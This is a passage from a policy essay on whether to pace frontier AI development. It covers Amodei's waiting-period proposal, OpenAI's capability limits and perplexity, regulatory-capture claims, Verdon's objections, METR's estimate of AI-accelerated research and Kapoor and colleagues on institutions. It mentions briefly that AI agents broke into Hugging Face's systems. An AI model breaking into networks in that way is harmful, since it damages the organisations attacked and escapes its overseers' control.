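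This is an odd argument for siding with the accelerationists. Some effective altruists do want to know whether AI systems can suffer, but Verdon's measure of what is good gives human beings no special place. A voter who dislikes ranking machine minds alongside Americans has at least as much reason to distrust e/acc as to distrust effective altruism.

The memo's remark about foreigners is fairer, since effective altruists do count a life in Malawi as much as one in Michigan. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch the movement, is proud of this. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) replied that the movement had directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 for each life. People can reasonably think that a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners, but that would not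 show that AI is safe.

Not all the people asking for a slowdown were effective altruists. Accelerationists had cheered for Altman in 2023, when they thought safety campaigners had fired him. Amodei has denied belonging to the effective altruism movement, although Scribner notes that Time found deep ties to it among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Whether an AI agent can break into a company's computers does not depend on what the person reporting it thinks about animal welfare.

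The campaign against effective altruism doesn't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that hostility to AI had grown since the campaign began. The campaign may have had little to do with the rise in hostility, because the Hugging Face attack and the executives' warnings came in the same months.

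### What the pacing proposals would do

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. In an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves. The tools matter because countries can't keep an agreement to slow down unless each can check that the others are keeping it.

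Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. Developers would have to assess their models' risks and accept outside testing, and evaluators would work inside their laboratories. The government could block a training run it judged too dangerous. A developer with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

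The wait would matter little at an ordinary pace of development, but a great deal if AI began to build its successors quickly. It could, for example, add 75 days to the time needed to build each new generation.

| Days needed to build a generation | Generations a year without the wait | Generations a year with it |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 4.3 |

The rule would allow at most about five generations a year, however fast the AI became. Like Land's thermostat, it would restrain the process more as the process sped up. Developers could weaken the rule by dividing one large improvement into several small ones, none of which counted as "much stronger".

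A wait of this length also does little harm by the earlier calculation, in which a year's delay did as much harm as an extra 0.24 percentage points of extinction risk. Assuming, as before, that AI would save 20 million lives a year, a 75-day wait is equivalent to about 0.05 points of added risk. Five such waits would be equivalent to about 0.25 points, so the case for them depends on what the evaluators do with the time.

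On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Under their proposal, progress would depend on evidence of safety rather than on the passage of time, as it does under Amodei's wait. The proposal requires a way to measure how capable a model is, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity.

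Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might give each correct word a probability of one half, for a perplexity of 2. Perplexity is easy to calculate, and for many years models with lower perplexity were usually more capable in other ways too.

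Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies also train models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

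Perplexity is also a strange way to compare AI with people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were already worse at next-token prediction than quite small models. Those models were superhuman by Pachocki's measure but could not have done an office job. Regulators should instead test directly for the abilities that worry them, such as breaking into networks or running AI research unaided, though such tests are harder to standardise.

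### Would pacing help the companies that ask for it?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and used to be his "AI czar", called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture is when a company gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. Sacks had been saying for years that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" spreads fear of AI, and that companies like Anthropic talk about safety to handicap their competitors. In a post that Futrelle quotes, he described the final aim as "Global AI Governance", a power grab by bureaucrats.

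Trump made nearly the opposite complaint. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump and Sacks were both talking about the leading developers, and the same strict rules can't both ruin and enrich them, though they might ruin some companies and enrich others.

Some of Amodei's plan would probably favour large companies. A $20 million risk assessment would be a minor burden for Anthropic but a severe one for a startup. The waiting period would instead hold back the leader, because the company with the strongest model has to stop first, giving its rivals two or three months to catch up. A startup far behind the frontier would never have to wait. The leading companies might still like the rule because it would prevent a rival from suddenly leaving them behind, and a company selling shares to the public would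 want to tell investors about that protection.

Lawmakers could limit regulatory capture by applying the rules only to the most capable models and having independent evaluators run the tests. How the law is written matters more than whether Amodei is sincere. Both sides' motives are open to suspicion. Jensen Huang, who agreed with Trump that the alarm was excessive, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

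### Verdon's case against a pause

Verdon objects that a pause takes power from everyone except those who enforce it. He fears a future with a few approved systems that no outsider can challenge. This is a strong concern with a pause, because a government that limits AI has to decide who may still train a powerful model.

He also thinks a pause would fail because, as he and Hsu discussed, some people would ignore it and those who obeyed would be left behind.

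Events in 2026 have made the first of these worries more reasonable. Trump's government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused the military, and it temporarily banned one of Anthropic's models. Amodei would give the same government the power to block training runs. A president could use that power against a company whose politics he disliked and call the decision a safety measure. Any such law would need published criteria and quick court appeals.

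But the government did these things without a pacing law, so rejecting one would not protect companies from political pressure. Acceleration can centralise power too, if the developer with the best model uses it to pull further ahead. That developer may keep its strongest systems inside the company for months, where customers and rivals cannot examine them. Slowing the leaders would give other developers, including those who publish their models openly, more time to keep up.

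The second worry is hard to dismiss when one country acts alone. If American developers waited 75 days for each generation, they would lose about ten months over four generations, which could use up their lead over China. Altman answered that companies need their government's help with international coordination. Verdon predicted that countries will not cooperate, and Trump's rejection of an international slowdown makes that more likely, though it doesn't show that they couldn't.

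### What changes when AI speeds up AI research

People were arguing in 2022 about whether to speed up AI development, and by late 2026 AI was itself speeding it up to some extent. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a clear way to check the result, such as making a program pass a set of tests. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

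This weakens the original case for e/acc, which was that pessimism was about to stall a technology that needed encouragement. It also makes safety work harder. A team that needs six months to evaluate a model used to finish before the next big improvement, but if progress is twice as fast, the model may be obsolete before the team finishes.

METR's estimate that the speed of progress doubled covers one company and doesn't show that a runaway process will follow. At a steady double speed, three years bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the speed instead doubled every year, to two, four and then eight times the old rate, three years would bring fourteen years' worth.

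Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and it supports Verdon's complaint that a few companies know things about AI that nobody else is allowed to see. METR separately judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

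On 10 November Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this more on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress than on what it had observed current models do. By then a frontier AI company was planning for faster progress and asking for rules to slow it, while the president called the danger a hoax.

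### Are institutions the real brake?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how quickly AI changes the world will depend more on people and organisations than on its capabilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence.

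Electric motors are a good precedent. Factory owners could buy them in the 1890s, but many simply put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. A better motor would not have helped much in the meantime, because the buildings were the problem. Similarly, even if an AI designs a promising drug in an afternoon, doctors still have to test it on patients for several years.

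Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so the two findings are compatible. For example, a model can get better at passing software tests every month without getting much better at deciding which research is worth doing.

Their argument applies better to AI's benefits than to its harms. A hospital has to approve new software, train its staff and consider the risk of lawsuits before an AI can help its patients, but someone who wants to attack the hospital's computers doesn't. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, didn't need any institution to adopt them first. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research on the day they finish training it, so slow adoption does least to restrain that research, which is what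 Amodei wants to slow down.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that institutions need reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Better-protected computer networks and hospitals that can work without them would help whether or not AI development slows. Much of this work would also fit Buterin's d/acc, and Verdon could support it without giving any government control over who trains a model.

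If they are right about the benefits, accelerationists have had the wrong priorities. A follower of e/acc who wanted people to live longer and richer lives would spend less time opposing rules on frontier models and more time trying to speed up clinical trials and building permits.
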